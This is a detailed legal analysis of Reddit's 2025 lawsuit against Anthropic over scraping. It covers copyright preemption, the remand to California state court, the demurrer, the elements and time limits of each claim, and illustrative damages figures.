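A spokesperson for Anthropic told TheWrap, "We disagree with Reddit's claims and will defend ourselves vigorously." The statement did not address the logs, the paper or the licence talks, but that reveals little because companies that have just been sued seldom discuss the evidence in public.

Anthropic had described its crawling in general terms in July 2024, when 404 Media asked about the million hits on iFixit. It sent the reporter a company blog post in which it said that it develops its models from several sources, including public web data collected with a crawler, "as per industry standard". Website owners who objected had to block ClaudeBot, as iFixit did in its robots.txt file that week. This opt-out policy treats a site as open to crawling unless its owner objects. Reddit had objected, so the policy does not explain any later visits.

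In a 2023 letter to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Newsday, Anthropic also defended the way it trained Claude as "a quintessentially lawful use of materials", arguing that it copied text only to analyse a large body of data statistically. This defence addresses copyright but not the accusation that Anthropic broke a contract or misled people about its crawler.

At a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer briefly previewed its defence to the contract claim, calling Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic had not yet had to answer the factual allegations then.

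### Why Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement

Several commentators noticed that Reddit's suit was not a copyright case, unlike most of the well-known lawsuits over AI training. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)* grouped it with earlier disputes over scraping, such as Meta's suit against the data-collection company Bright Data.

The simplest explanation for why Reddit didn't sue for copyright infringement is that its users own the copyright in most of what Anthropic allegedly copied. Reddit also had tactical reasons. A copyright claim would have let Anthropic argue fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, which is not a defence to breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that copyright claims are "harder to prove" and that state law gives Reddit "more levers to protect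 their data" (*Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*).

Reddit's decision not to claim copyright infringement looks shrewder in hindsight. On 23 June 2025, less than three weeks after Reddit sued, a federal court gave a mixed ruling on fair use in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic over pirated books. The ruling distinguished between how Anthropic got the books and how it used them. Anthropic agreed that September to settle the case for $1.5 billion. Reddit's lawyers drew on the same distinction, writing that whether Anthropic can steal books from a bookstore is a different question from whether it can train on books it acquired lawfully.

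The comparison is too favorable to Reddit, which displays its pages publicly and still has them after a bot copies them. A closer one would be a free museum that lets everyone in but forbids photography. Visitors may well be bound by that rule, but only if they accepted it, and a photographer who breaks it has not stolen the paintings. Anthropic's lawyers objected instead that Reddit had put the "mere labels" of contract and tort on a complaint about copying.

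## July 2025 to March 2026: was this a copyright case?

Anthropic removed the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, a month after Reddit filed it. In its notice of removal, Anthropic argued that most of Reddit's claims were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). If Anthropic was right, Reddit stood to lose most of its claims. It took almost nine months to settle which court should hear the case.

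### What was at stake

Anthropic had just won part of a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors had brought over pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but he let the claims over pirated copies go forward (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*, 2025). Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The case settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. In April 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín (2026) was still ordering the lawyers to deal with objections to the settlement.

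That ruling would not help Anthropic against a contract claim. A company that breaks an agreement not to scrape a website cannot excuse the breach by showing that it used the text in a new and valuable way. Reddit told the court that Anthropic was raising fair use against "a hypothetical claim that Reddit never alleged".

Ownership mattered at least as much. Reddit cannot sue over its users' copyrights, so a judge who decided that its claims were really copyright claims would probably have dismissed them without ruling on fair use. Only the users could then sue for copyright infringement, and few of them are likely to hire a lawyer over their comments.

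Reddit could fairly call that a gap in the law. Anthropic could reply that Congress intended it, since the Copyright Act gives control over copying to authors and not to companies that host their writing.

### How Anthropic got the case into federal court

A plaintiff normally controls whether a case is heard in state or federal court by choosing what to claim. Reddit pleaded only California law, and a defendant cannot remove such a case to federal court just by raising a federal defence, even if both sides agree that the defence is the only issue in dispute. Copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state claims asserting equivalent rights, is ordinarily such a defence.

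Anthropic relied on an exception called complete preemption. Some federal statutes govern a subject so completely that courts treat any state claim within it as a federal claim from the start. In its motion of 29 August 2025, Reddit stressed that this is rare, and cited a 2003 ruling that the Supreme Court had recognised only three such statutes, which cover union contracts, employee benefits and the interest national banks charge. Reddit added that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had not decided whether the Copyright Act has the same effect. Appeals courts elsewhere, including the Second Circuit in New York, have held that it does.

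District judges in California have filled the gap with the test for the ordinary preemption defence. Judge Trina Thompson, who decided Reddit's motion, also used that test but put the burden on Anthropic. A federal court must send a case back to state court if it has any doubt about its jurisdiction, so Reddit could win a close question at this stage and still lose it later, when Anthropic raised preemption as a defence.

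Anthropic needed only one claim to give the federal court jurisdiction, because a federal court with jurisdiction over one claim can usually hear others that arise from the same facts. It could therefore concede that copyright law did not displace the trespass claim, and challenge only parts of the unfair competition claim. Reddit asked the judge to send any surviving claims back to state court, even if copyright law displaced others.

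The case first went to Judge Susan Illston, who must have seemed favorable to Reddit. In *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023), she had held that copyright law did not displace claims that a company scraped competitors' websites in breach of the sites' terms, and Reddit quoted that ruling to her. Anthropic argued that scraping posts to train a model was a "quintessential" copyright matter (Shekhawat 2026, *Reddit Stock Up After Receiving 'Motion To Remand' Against Anthropic*). By March 2026 the case had passed to Thompson.

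### The extra element

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state claim only if the claim meets two conditions. The work in dispute must be of a kind that copyright covers, and the state right must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which are chiefly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display the work.

Courts test for equivalence by looking for an extra element, something the plaintiff must prove beyond copying. That element must change what the claim is about. If a state made it a tort to copy a poem on purpose, the plaintiff would have to prove intent, which copyright law does not require. But the wrong would still be copying, so federal law would displace the tort.

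*Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), a Ninth Circuit decision that Thompson applied, provides an example of a sufficient extra element. A screenwriter said Miramax had used his ideas in the poker film *Rounders*. The court let him sue for breach of contract because he alleged that the studio had implicitly promised to pay for them.

Anthropic won on the first condition. Thompson found that Reddit's content "at least, is the kind of work covered by the Copyright Act", as Rijo reported, and cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that copyright can protect commercial websites. Disclaiming ownership of the posts did not help Reddit, because the condition concerns the type of work, not who holds the rights to it. The motion therefore depended on whether Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims.

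### The tentative ruling and the hearing

Thompson published a tentative ruling in Reddit's favor on 20 March 2026, four days before the hearing. She wrote that none of the claims "seeks to vindicate rights equivalent to those protected by copyright", according to MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Reddit's Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026) reported that she relied on Reddit's allegations that Anthropic broke the site's rules and exploited users' personal data without consent.

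At the hearing on 24 March, Thompson pressed Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, on his argument that scraping amounts to copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). Rijo, drawing on the transcript, reported that Anthropic's counsel agreed with the judge that the User Agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping.

This apparent concession supports the view that Reddit's agreement regulates how visitors behave on the site, but it also fits Anthropic's argument. If Reddit lets bots load its pages and objects only when they take the text away, it is objecting to copying, which copyright law governs.

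But the agreement is stricter than that exchange suggests. As Reddit described it to the court, it also forbids crawling that violates robots.txt and conduct that could overburden the site. A bot that ignored robots.txt and loaded ten thousand pages would break the agreement even if it kept none of them, and it would be odd to call that a copyright dispute.

### Thompson's answer on each claim

Thompson signed her 12-page order on 28 March, and the court entered it on 30 March. She held that all five claims had an extra element and sent the case back to San Francisco Superior Court. The table draws on Reddit's motion and on summaries of the order by the law firms Loeb & Loeb and Crowell & Moring (*Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*, 2026).

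| Claim | Did Anthropic say copyright law displaced it? | Extra element Reddit named | Thompson's reason for sparing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Yes | A binding promise, with terms on access to the site and its use | The agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's systems |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes | Anthropic gained by breaking a contract | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing |
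| Trespass to chattels | No | Undisputed | Much the same reasons as for unjust enrichment |
| Tortious interference | Yes | Reddit's privacy promises to its users | The claim protects privacy, not control over copying |
| Unfair competition | In part | Trespass, interference and false statements | Each kind of unfair practice requires something beyond copying |

Thompson's reasoning on the contract claim is strongest for terms about access. A rule against overloading Reddit's servers has no counterpart in copyright law. A rule against commercial use of the posts is closer to copyright, especially when Reddit seeks lost licence fees, which are payment for the use of text. According to Crowell & Moring, Thompson held that the restriction on scraping for commercial use was also different in kind from copyright, because the agreement as a whole imposes duties beyond those in the Copyright Act.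 Another judge could reasonably consider each term separately.

The ruling on unjust enrichment seems the weakest. Reddit pleaded this claim as an alternative, in case a court finds that it had no contract with Anthropic, but the extra element it named in its motion was Anthropic's breach of that contract, which could not exist without a contract. Thompson relied instead on allegations that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance. Both concern how Anthropic got the posts, and a plaintiff does not generally have to prove either to win an unjust enrichment claim, so it is unclear that they are elements of the claim.

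Reddit had a stronger argument on tortious interference. It relied on *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished use from copying and let a chip maker sue a rival for getting the chip maker's customers to use its software in ways their licences forbade. Reddit argued that Anthropic's continued storage of posts stops Reddit from giving users control over what they have written. Thompson accepted that the claim concerned users' privacy, which copyright law does not protect. A user who deletes a post about an illness usually wants people to stop reading it, which a royalty would not achieve.

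Thompson had to consider the unfair competition claim in three parts, because California forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The unlawful part rests on the trespass and interference claims. The fraudulent part rests on Anthropic's alleged false statements, which copyright infringement does not require. But according to Loeb & Loeb, Thompson found the unfair part adequate because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had misappropriated its content, which is hard to distinguish from copying.

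### Courts that have ruled the other way

Most federal appeals courts that have considered contract claims about copying would probably side with Reddit. They usually start from *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a man bought a phone directory on CD-ROM under a licence for private use, then put the listings online commercially. The Seventh Circuit let the publisher enforce the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a copyright binds everyone. The Ninth Circuit has used the same reasoning, and Reddit told Thompson that it was enforcing only its own contract with Anthropic.

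For example, Reddit may have no contract to enforce against a researcher who only downloads old posts from the Pushshift archive, but a copyright owner could still sue that researcher.

The distinction is less convincing for Reddit's live site. A contract that supposedly binds every visitor closely resembles a right against the world. There may also be no contract. *ProCD*'s customer had to click past the licence to use the program, whereas Reddit relies on a link to its terms. *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised this as an attempt to enforce a "browsewrap", a contract that a website says visitors accept merely by browsing. Without a contract, Reddit would also lose the main extra element.

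Some appeals courts are less favorable to contract claims. Reddit acknowledged in a footnote that the Sixth Circuit generally applies preemption when a contract does nothing except prohibit copying. Reddit did not cite *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), which is closer to its own situation. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics under licence from their owners, sued Google in a New York state court after lyrics from its site appeared in Google's search results. Its terms of service barred commercial copying. Google moved the case to federal court, where the judge refused to send it back and then dismissed it. The Second Circuit agreed.

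Genius, like Reddit, was using its terms of service to control words that belonged to other people. The ruling did not bind Thompson, who sits in a different circuit, and the Second Circuit issued it as a summary order, which carries less weight than a full opinion. Reddit's complaint is also broader than Genius's, because it alleges harm to Reddit's servers and its users' privacy. Still, *Genius* is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's argument was as far-fetched as Reddit claimed.

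#### *X Corp. v. Bright Data*

Anthropic's best precedent came from Thompson's district. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that scraped public posts and sold them. X's users owned their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive licence, as Reddit's users do. X's terms also banned scraping. Judge William Alsup, who decided *Bartz* a year later, presided over the case.

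Alsup dismissed the case. He found that X had not alleged enough harm to support its claims about access to its systems. He held that its state-law claims about scraping and selling posts conflicted with copyright law. X was trying to control who could copy and distribute posts that belonged to its users, some of whom might be happy for anyone to copy them. Its claims would also have let it forbid uses that copyright law deliberately permits.

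The same reasoning would apply to Reddit. A linguist might scrape 10,000 Reddit comments to study how slang spreads and publish only word counts. Copyright law would very likely treat that as fair use, but Reddit's agreement would forbid it without Reddit's permission. In effect, Reddit could prevent a use that the comments' copyright owners would have to allow, even though it does not own the comments.

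Reddit answered *Bright Data* in another footnote, mainly on procedural grounds. Alsup had relied on conflict preemption, under which a court asks whether a state claim obstructs Congress's aims. This doctrine is separate from the two-part test in section 301, and the Ninth Circuit has held that it can only be a defence. So even if *Bright Data* was right, Anthropic could not use it to get into federal court. That was a sound answer to the removal, but Anthropic could still use Alsup's reasoning as a defence later.

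Reddit can also distinguish its case from X's suit against Bright Data on the facts, since it alleges that Anthropic made false statements about its crawler and interfered with promises to delete posts. These points help Reddit's fraud and privacy allegations more than its demand for the licence fees that Anthropic never paid, which resembles what X wanted.

#### Reddit's own loss in New York

Four months after Thompson's order, a federal judge in New York reached the opposite result on two similar claims in Reddit's case against Perplexity and the scraping firms. The judge dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, holding that each was essentially about unauthorised copying, Loeb & Loeb reported. In December 2025, the court in *Ziff Davis* had similarly ruled against claims over OpenAI's training. According to Barry Sookman, that ruling confirmed earlier decisions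 that copyright law displaces unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models.

Reddit filed the New York case in federal court itself, unlike its case against Anthropic, so the judge did not have to resolve doubts in favour of a state court. Reddit also says that the New York defendants took its posts from Google's results, not directly from its site, which makes it harder to argue that they broke Reddit's terms. Neither difference fully explains why the two courts ruled differently. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic looks vulnerable in any court that does not resolve doubts against Anthropic.

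### What the order did not settle

Some of Thompson's language goes further than her decision required. She wrote that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound" by the User Agreement, and that Reddit had "met its burden of proof" on intentional interference, as Rijo reported. Read alone, these sentences suggest that Reddit had proved two of its claims.

The sentences in Judge Thompson's ruling are best read as describing what Reddit alleged, not as findings of fact. Reddit told the court that a judge deciding a motion to remand may look only at the complaint and the notice of removal. Thompson had no engineers' testimony or server logs to examine, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations. Anthropic also bore the burden at that stage because it was trying to keep the case in federal court. Crowell & Moring similarly told clients that how such claims "will ultimately fare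 remains to be seen".

Anthropic could not appeal because Section 1447(d) of the federal judicial code bars review of an order that returns a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction, even if the judge was wrong. There are exceptions for some civil rights cases and suits against federal officers. Congress wanted the bar to stop defendants from delaying cases for years by arguing over which court should hear them.

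Nobody can appeal the ruling, but the Supreme Court said in *Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust* (2006) that a state court is free to reject the reasoning behind such an order. Anthropic therefore lost its choice of court but kept its copyright argument. If the trial court rejects that argument, Anthropic can take it to California's appeal courts and eventually ask the US Supreme Court to hear it.

Anthropic raised the argument again in June 2026 in a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the allegations, even if true, do not support a valid claim. It argued that the rights Reddit asserted are equivalent to copyright and also conflict with it, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). That covers both section 301 and the conflict argument from *Bright Data*, which Thompson's ruling on jurisdiction could not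 resolve. Anthropic also argued that Reddit had not alleged enough facts.

Reddit had fought to return to state court, but the state precedents are not all in its favour. In *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), a dispute over rights in music recordings, the California Court of Appeal held that a contract claim avoids copyright preemption only if the promise creates a right that differs from copyright. That decision binds trial judges in San Francisco, while the Ninth Circuit rulings more favourable to Reddit are only persuasive there. Reddit had distinguished *Kabehie* in federal court by arguing that its own agreement governs access to the site, an argument that matters more in state court.

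Judge Harold Kahn heard the demurrer for nearly two hours on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims ultimately rest on the copying of public posts. Reddit replied that Anthropic had also violated its privacy policy and other limits on the use of people's data. Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reported that Kahn questioned Anthropic intensively and appeared receptive to the privacy argument, but did not indicate how he would rule.

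In one respect, Anthropic faced a harder task before Kahn than before Thompson. A single copyright claim would have kept the whole case in federal court, but on a demurrer Anthropic has to defeat each claim separately. California judges also generally do not use a demurrer to dismiss part of a claim. If Reddit's contract claim is valid as to overloaded servers, for example, the whole claim can go forward, and the argument over whether Reddit can recover licence fees for its users' words has to wait.

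## What Reddit must prove in San Francisco

Anthropic also argues in its demurrer, on grounds unrelated to copyright, that Reddit "fails to allege facts sufficient for a viable cause of action", according to MLex. Under California law, each of Reddit's five claims has its own elements, which are the facts Reddit must allege in its complaint and later prove are more likely than not true.

Reddit does not need evidence yet. If Judge Kahn finds that a claim does not allege enough facts, he would ordinarily let Reddit amend its complaint. If he rejects the demurrer, Anthropic has to answer the allegations.

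### Breach of contract

Reddit has to show that it had a contract with Anthropic, that it met its own obligations, that Anthropic broke the contract and that Reddit lost something as a result. The first is the hardest. In its federal motion, Reddit wrote that Anthropic accepted the User Agreement each time the company or its bots "accessed or logged on to" the site. The difference between accessing and logging on matters because anyone who registers an account agrees to the terms, but a crawler can load public pages without an account and without anyone at Anthropic clicking to accept them.

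*Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) is the main precedent against Reddit. Kevin Nguyen ordered two discounted tablets from the bookseller's website, and Barnes & Noble cancelled the order. When he sued, it argued that its terms of use required arbitration. Every page had a link to those terms, close to the buttons he pressed to check out, but the site never asked him to agree to them. The Ninth Circuit held that the link alone did not bind him, because a website's owner is responsible for making its terms noticeable to shoppers. The California Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Long v. Provide Commerce* (2016), a case about an online florist, and that decision binds trial judges in San Francisco.

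Nguyen had never read the terms, whereas Reddit alleges that it told Anthropic directly that its scraping broke them. Courts enforce posted terms much more readily against someone who knows about them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company queried a database of internet domain owners every day and saw the terms after each query. It admitted knowing the terms but said it had never accepted them. The Second Circuit compared the company to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day, after seeing the sign with the price, and insists that he never agreed to pay. Under a similar rule in California's Civil Code, a person who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a transaction also consents to the obligations he knows about.

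Anthropic can reply that it declined Reddit's terms, citing its public statement in July 2024 that it had put Reddit on its block list. But if its bots kept fetching pages after that, a court would probably give more weight to what they did than to what a spokesperson told a reporter.

The argument from knowledge also applies only from the date Anthropic learned of the terms, which Reddit's summary of its complaint does not give. Huffman publicly accused Anthropic in July 2024, so the contract claim looks fairly good from about then. It looks much weaker for 2021 to 2023, when Anthropic probably collected most of whatever Reddit text it has.

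An Anthropic account on Reddit could fill that gap, as *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit their jobs. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, because scraping pages open to everyone probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, however, Judge Edward Chen found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted when it signed up for LinkedIn's services. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

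Meta lost a similar contract claim before the same judge in January 2024. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, but it scraped public pages while logged out. Chen ruled that Meta's terms "do not bar logged-off scraping of public data", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in its comparison of the two lawsuits. He read the terms as governing what people did as users of Meta's services, and he did not count a logged-out scraper as a user.

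Reddit's terms are broader than Meta's and apply to anyone who accesses the site, so Reddit may avoid Meta's problem. Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic agreed to the terms, because a company cannot bind someone to a contract just by writing that it applies to them.

After the remand, Crowell & Moring advised clients that user agreements and technical safeguards "can serve as independent grounds for liability". That seems right for sites that require a login, but for pages anyone can open, warning the scraper directly would probably strengthen a site's case more than adding to its terms.

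### Trespass to chattels

Of Reddit's five claims, trespass to chattels is the safest from Anthropic's copyright argument but has the least evidence of harm. The claim requires actual harm to the property or to the owner's ability to use it, unlike trespass to land, which a person can commit by walking across a field without permission, even if they do no damage.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to computers in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company, each to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and ignored a demand to stop. The court ruled for him four to three. His emails had not damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down, and the work time employees lost reading them was not an injury to the computers.

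Hamidi may have sent about 200,000 messages to a system much smaller than Reddit's, twice the number of visits that Reddit alleges. Reddit has more than 100 million visitors a day. If each loads only one page, the site gets 100,000 visits about every 90 seconds. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots made that many over roughly ten months. Any requests that Reddit refused would have used less capacity than those it answered.

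Reddit alleges that the bots "diminished" its servers' capacity, which may be enough to survive a demurrer. It adds that such visits will do more damage if they are "continued or replicated unchecked". A similar argument succeeded in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a federal judge stopped a price-comparison site from crawling eBay, partly because other crawlers might follow its example. But Bidder's Edge made around 100,000 requests a day and accounted for up to 1.5% of eBay's traffic. In *Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court accepted such rulings only where the defendant had impaired the computers or threatened to.

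Reddit can also point to higher bills, since it pays its content delivery networks according to how much they deliver. Anthropic could argue that a slightly larger bill is not an injury to Reddit's property. It could also argue that some of the property belongs to other companies, because the networks run their own servers and Reddit rents much of its other computing.

Reddit would need to find many more visits to win more than a token sum on this claim. It might find in its logs, for example, that unnamed crawlers working for Anthropic hit the site millions of times a day and slowed it for human readers. The million hits in one day that iFixit complained about would better support a trespass claim, especially for a site of iFixit's size.

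### Tortious interference

In its interference claim, Reddit says that Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep promises to its own users. Interference cases usually involve someone who persuades a rival's supplier to break its contract.

California law allows such a claim in principle. Reddit has to show that it had a valid contract with its users, that Anthropic knew about the contract and intentionally did something to disrupt it, and that the disruption happened and caused a loss. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), the California Supreme Court explained that a defendant may be liable for making the plaintiff's own performance more expensive or burdensome, even if the other party to the contract doesn't break it.

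Reddit says it promises users that it will protect their privacy in line with its Privacy Policy, give them "meaningful control" over their content, and impose protections when it licenses that content to others. The last promise does not help Reddit's case much, because Anthropic is not a licensee and so Reddit can keep that promise whatever Anthropic does. Reddit can also still delete a post from its own site when the author asks.

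That leaves the promise of control, the most plausible basis for the claim. Suppose someone deletes a post about an illness and Anthropic keeps a copy. Reddit's delete button then no longer does what the author expects. If Anthropic knew this and kept collecting posts, a jury might well think that it had undermined the arrangement between Reddit and its users. The New York court accepted a related theory about harm to Reddit's reputation, and Miller reported that Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument.

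Anthropic's best answer is that Reddit cannot create duties for outsiders by making promises to its users. If a newspaper promised its letter-writers to withdraw their letters on request, readers who kept old copies would not be committing a tort. Reddit would say that those readers obtained their copies honestly and Anthropic did not, so this claim depends heavily on Reddit's other claims.

To win its interference claim under California law, Reddit may have to prove that Anthropic committed a separate wrong, such as trespass or fraud. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that interfering with a contract that a party can end at will is a tort only if the defendant's act was independently wrongful. Reddit users can leave whenever they like, so Anthropic can argue that this rule applies to their contracts with Reddit. If it does, proving that Anthropic breached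 its own agreement with Reddit would probably not be enough.

Two of the four acts that Reddit lists look weak. Refusing to sign a licence and bypassing the Compliance API amount to the same complaint, and nobody has a general duty to sign a contract. The other two at least concern things Anthropic did, namely training on posts with no way to honour deletions and continuing to scrape after Reddit objected.

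The *hiQ* litigation also helps Anthropic somewhat. The Ninth Circuit saw little evidence that people with public LinkedIn profiles expected the information in them to stay private. Reddit can answer that someone who deletes a post clearly no longer wants the public to see it, but it would still have to show harm to Reddit itself, as opposed to the person who wrote the post.

### Unjust enrichment and unfair competition

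California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a claim in its own right. In *Melchior v. New Line Productions* (2003), the Court of Appeal said that California has no such cause of action and that the phrase only describes a result of other claims. Other panels have allowed the claim when the plaintiff shows that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. Many judges now avoid the dispute by treating unjust enrichment as a claim for restitution, meaning the return of what the defendant should not have kept.

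Reddit pleaded the claim as a fallback, arguing that Anthropic refused to pay it for "developing and maintaining a platform" that helped improve Claude. In its federal motion, Reddit relied on *Schrichte v. Tilleman* (2025), in which a federal court in Montana let a man sue over unpaid work on the defendant's software. The comparison is loose because the plaintiff in *Schrichte* had improved the defendant's product, while Reddit built a website for the public and let people read it for free.

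Anthropic can also argue that the benefit came mostly from the people who wrote the posts, whom Reddit does not pay either. That only partly answers the claim, because Reddit built the forums, the voting system and the delete button. Copyright preemption may still defeat the claim, as it defeated the counterpart claim in New York.

California's unfair competition law forbids a wide range of conduct but offers successful plaintiffs limited remedies. Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct. Reddit can probably show this. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that even a small economic loss is enough, and a few dollars of extra network charges would seem to qualify.

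Reddit then has to prove that Anthropic's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Whether it was unlawful depends largely on the trespass and interference claims. *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) sets a stricter test for unfairness when a company sues a direct competitor. The conduct has to violate the letter or spirit of the antitrust laws, or otherwise significantly threaten competition. Reddit named Anthropic as a competitor in its prospectus, which makes that test harder to avoid. Reddit's best argument under the test is that a developer that takes its data for free gains an advantage over Google and OpenAI, which pay.

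In fraud cases, courts generally ask whether the plaintiff relied on the false statement. Reddit would have to explain what it did or failed to do because it believed Anthropic's statement about the block list. If that statement was false, Reddit could have found out from its own server logs.

Winning the unfair competition claim would bring Reddit an injunction and restitution, but not damages. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company lost a commission of more than $30 million when South Korea bought a radar system from a rival bidder, allegedly because of bribes. The California Supreme Court held that the company could not recover the commission under the unfair competition law because it had never owned the money. A licence fee that Anthropic never paid looks very similar, so the claim is useful to Reddit mainly for getting an injunction.

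### How far back Reddit can go

Reddit says that Anthropic's misuse of its data dates from at least December 2021, three and a half years before Reddit sued on 4 June 2025. California sets a different time limit for each kind of claim. The ordinary limits, counted back from the filing date, are as follows.

| Claim | Usual limit | Earliest date covered |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written contract | 4 years | 4 June 2021 |
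| Unfair competition | 4 years | 4 June 2021 |
| Trespass to chattels | 3 years | 4 June 2022 |
| Tortious interference | 2 years | 4 June 2023 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years, or 3 if based on fraud | 4 June 2023 or 4 June 2022 |

The limitations period for the contract claim is long enough to cover the 2021 paper if a court treats website terms as a written contract. The period for the interference claim is too short to cover even the release of Claude in March 2023.

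Reddit has two ways to extend these periods. One is the discovery rule, which starts the clock for some claims only when the plaintiff knew or should have suspected that someone had wronged it. Reddit could say that it could not see what Anthropic was doing with its posts. Anthropic would point out that its researchers described their use of Reddit data in a public paper in December 2021. It could also cite Huffman's April 2023 complaint about companies crawling Reddit, made more than two years before the lawsuit. Huffman did not name Anthropic then, but a court could find that Reddit already had reason to investigate.

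Reddit could also argue that each scraping visit starts its own limitations period. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), the California Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let a copy-shop owner sue over recent overcharges on a leased copier, even though it was too late to sue over the first ones. All the visits Reddit says it logged after July 2024 are recent enough for every claim.

Under both the time limits and the rules on contract formation, Reddit is safest relying on the visits after July 2024, but those visits can account for only a tiny share of its text.

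### What the claims might be worth

The following illustrative figures compare a licence fee with the cost of the visits that Reddit alleges. They are not an estimate of what a court would award.

Suppose Anthropic owed a fee of $60 million a year, the amount Google reportedly pays, for the three years from January 2024 to December 2026. To estimate Reddit's cost, suppose Anthropic's bots made 100,000 successful visits of two megabytes each, and Reddit paid its delivery networks five cents a gigabyte. The visits would have transferred 200 gigabytes.

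Two other measures fall in between. One is Reddit's 2023 API price. The other assumes each visit yielded 100 comments and values each comment at 1.2 cents, its average share of the $203 million in Reddit's January 2024 licences.

| Measure (illustration only) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost licence fee | 3 years × $60 million | $180 million |
| Share of the 2024 licences | 10 million comments × 1.2 cents | $120,000 |
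| API list price | 100,000 requests × $0.24 per thousand | $24 |
| Cost of delivering the pages | 200 gigabytes × 5 cents | $10 |

The highest figure is 18 million times the lowest. Nearly all of that gap comes from a legal assumption about whether Anthropic should pay for access to everything on Reddit or only for what its bots took. The guesses about technical costs hardly matter. If Anthropic's bots had made a thousand times as many visits, and each had cost Reddit a hundred times as much, the total cost would still be only $1 million.

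The $60 million fee is also uncertain. *Reddit sues Anthropic, alleging its bots accessed Reddit more than 100,000 times* attributes the figure to a Bloomberg report that did not name the buyer. Google's licence covers more than training, so a licence for training alone might cost less. An award for three years would include 19 months after Reddit sued, and Reddit would need evidence that the misuse continued during those months.

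A more basic problem with recovering the fee is that Anthropic could have kept a promise not to scrape by staying away from Reddit and paying nothing. Contract damages are meant to put the plaintiff in the position it would have been in if the defendant had kept its promise, so Reddit would have to persuade the court that Anthropic would have bought a licence instead. The Google and OpenAI deals support that argument, but Anthropic never signed one, which weakens it.

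Unjust enrichment is a better basis for recovering the licensing fee, because a court could order Anthropic to hand over what it saved by not paying. But Reddit can normally use that claim only if it had no contract with Anthropic.

Punitive damages could raise the total, but California allows them only for torts, not for breach of contract, and Reddit would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual damages, though they may when very bad conduct causes little financial loss. Nine times the $10 delivery cost is $90, so Reddit needs a large actual loss on one of its tort claims for punitive damages to matter much to Anthropic.

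### Whether a court could order changes to Claude

A judge could easily order Anthropic to stop crawling Reddit. Orders to delete stored copies of Reddit posts and leave them out of future training would take more work but would still be practical. An order to remove the posts from a finished model would be harder still, because it would probably mean replacing the model.

Orders of this kind have some precedents, but they come from settlements, in which no judge had to decide, over a company's objection, whether the remedy was lawful. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed with the FTC to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The judgment that hiQ accepted required it to destroy scraped data and related code and algorithms. Anthropic's own settlement with book authors required it to destroy its pirated files but not its models.

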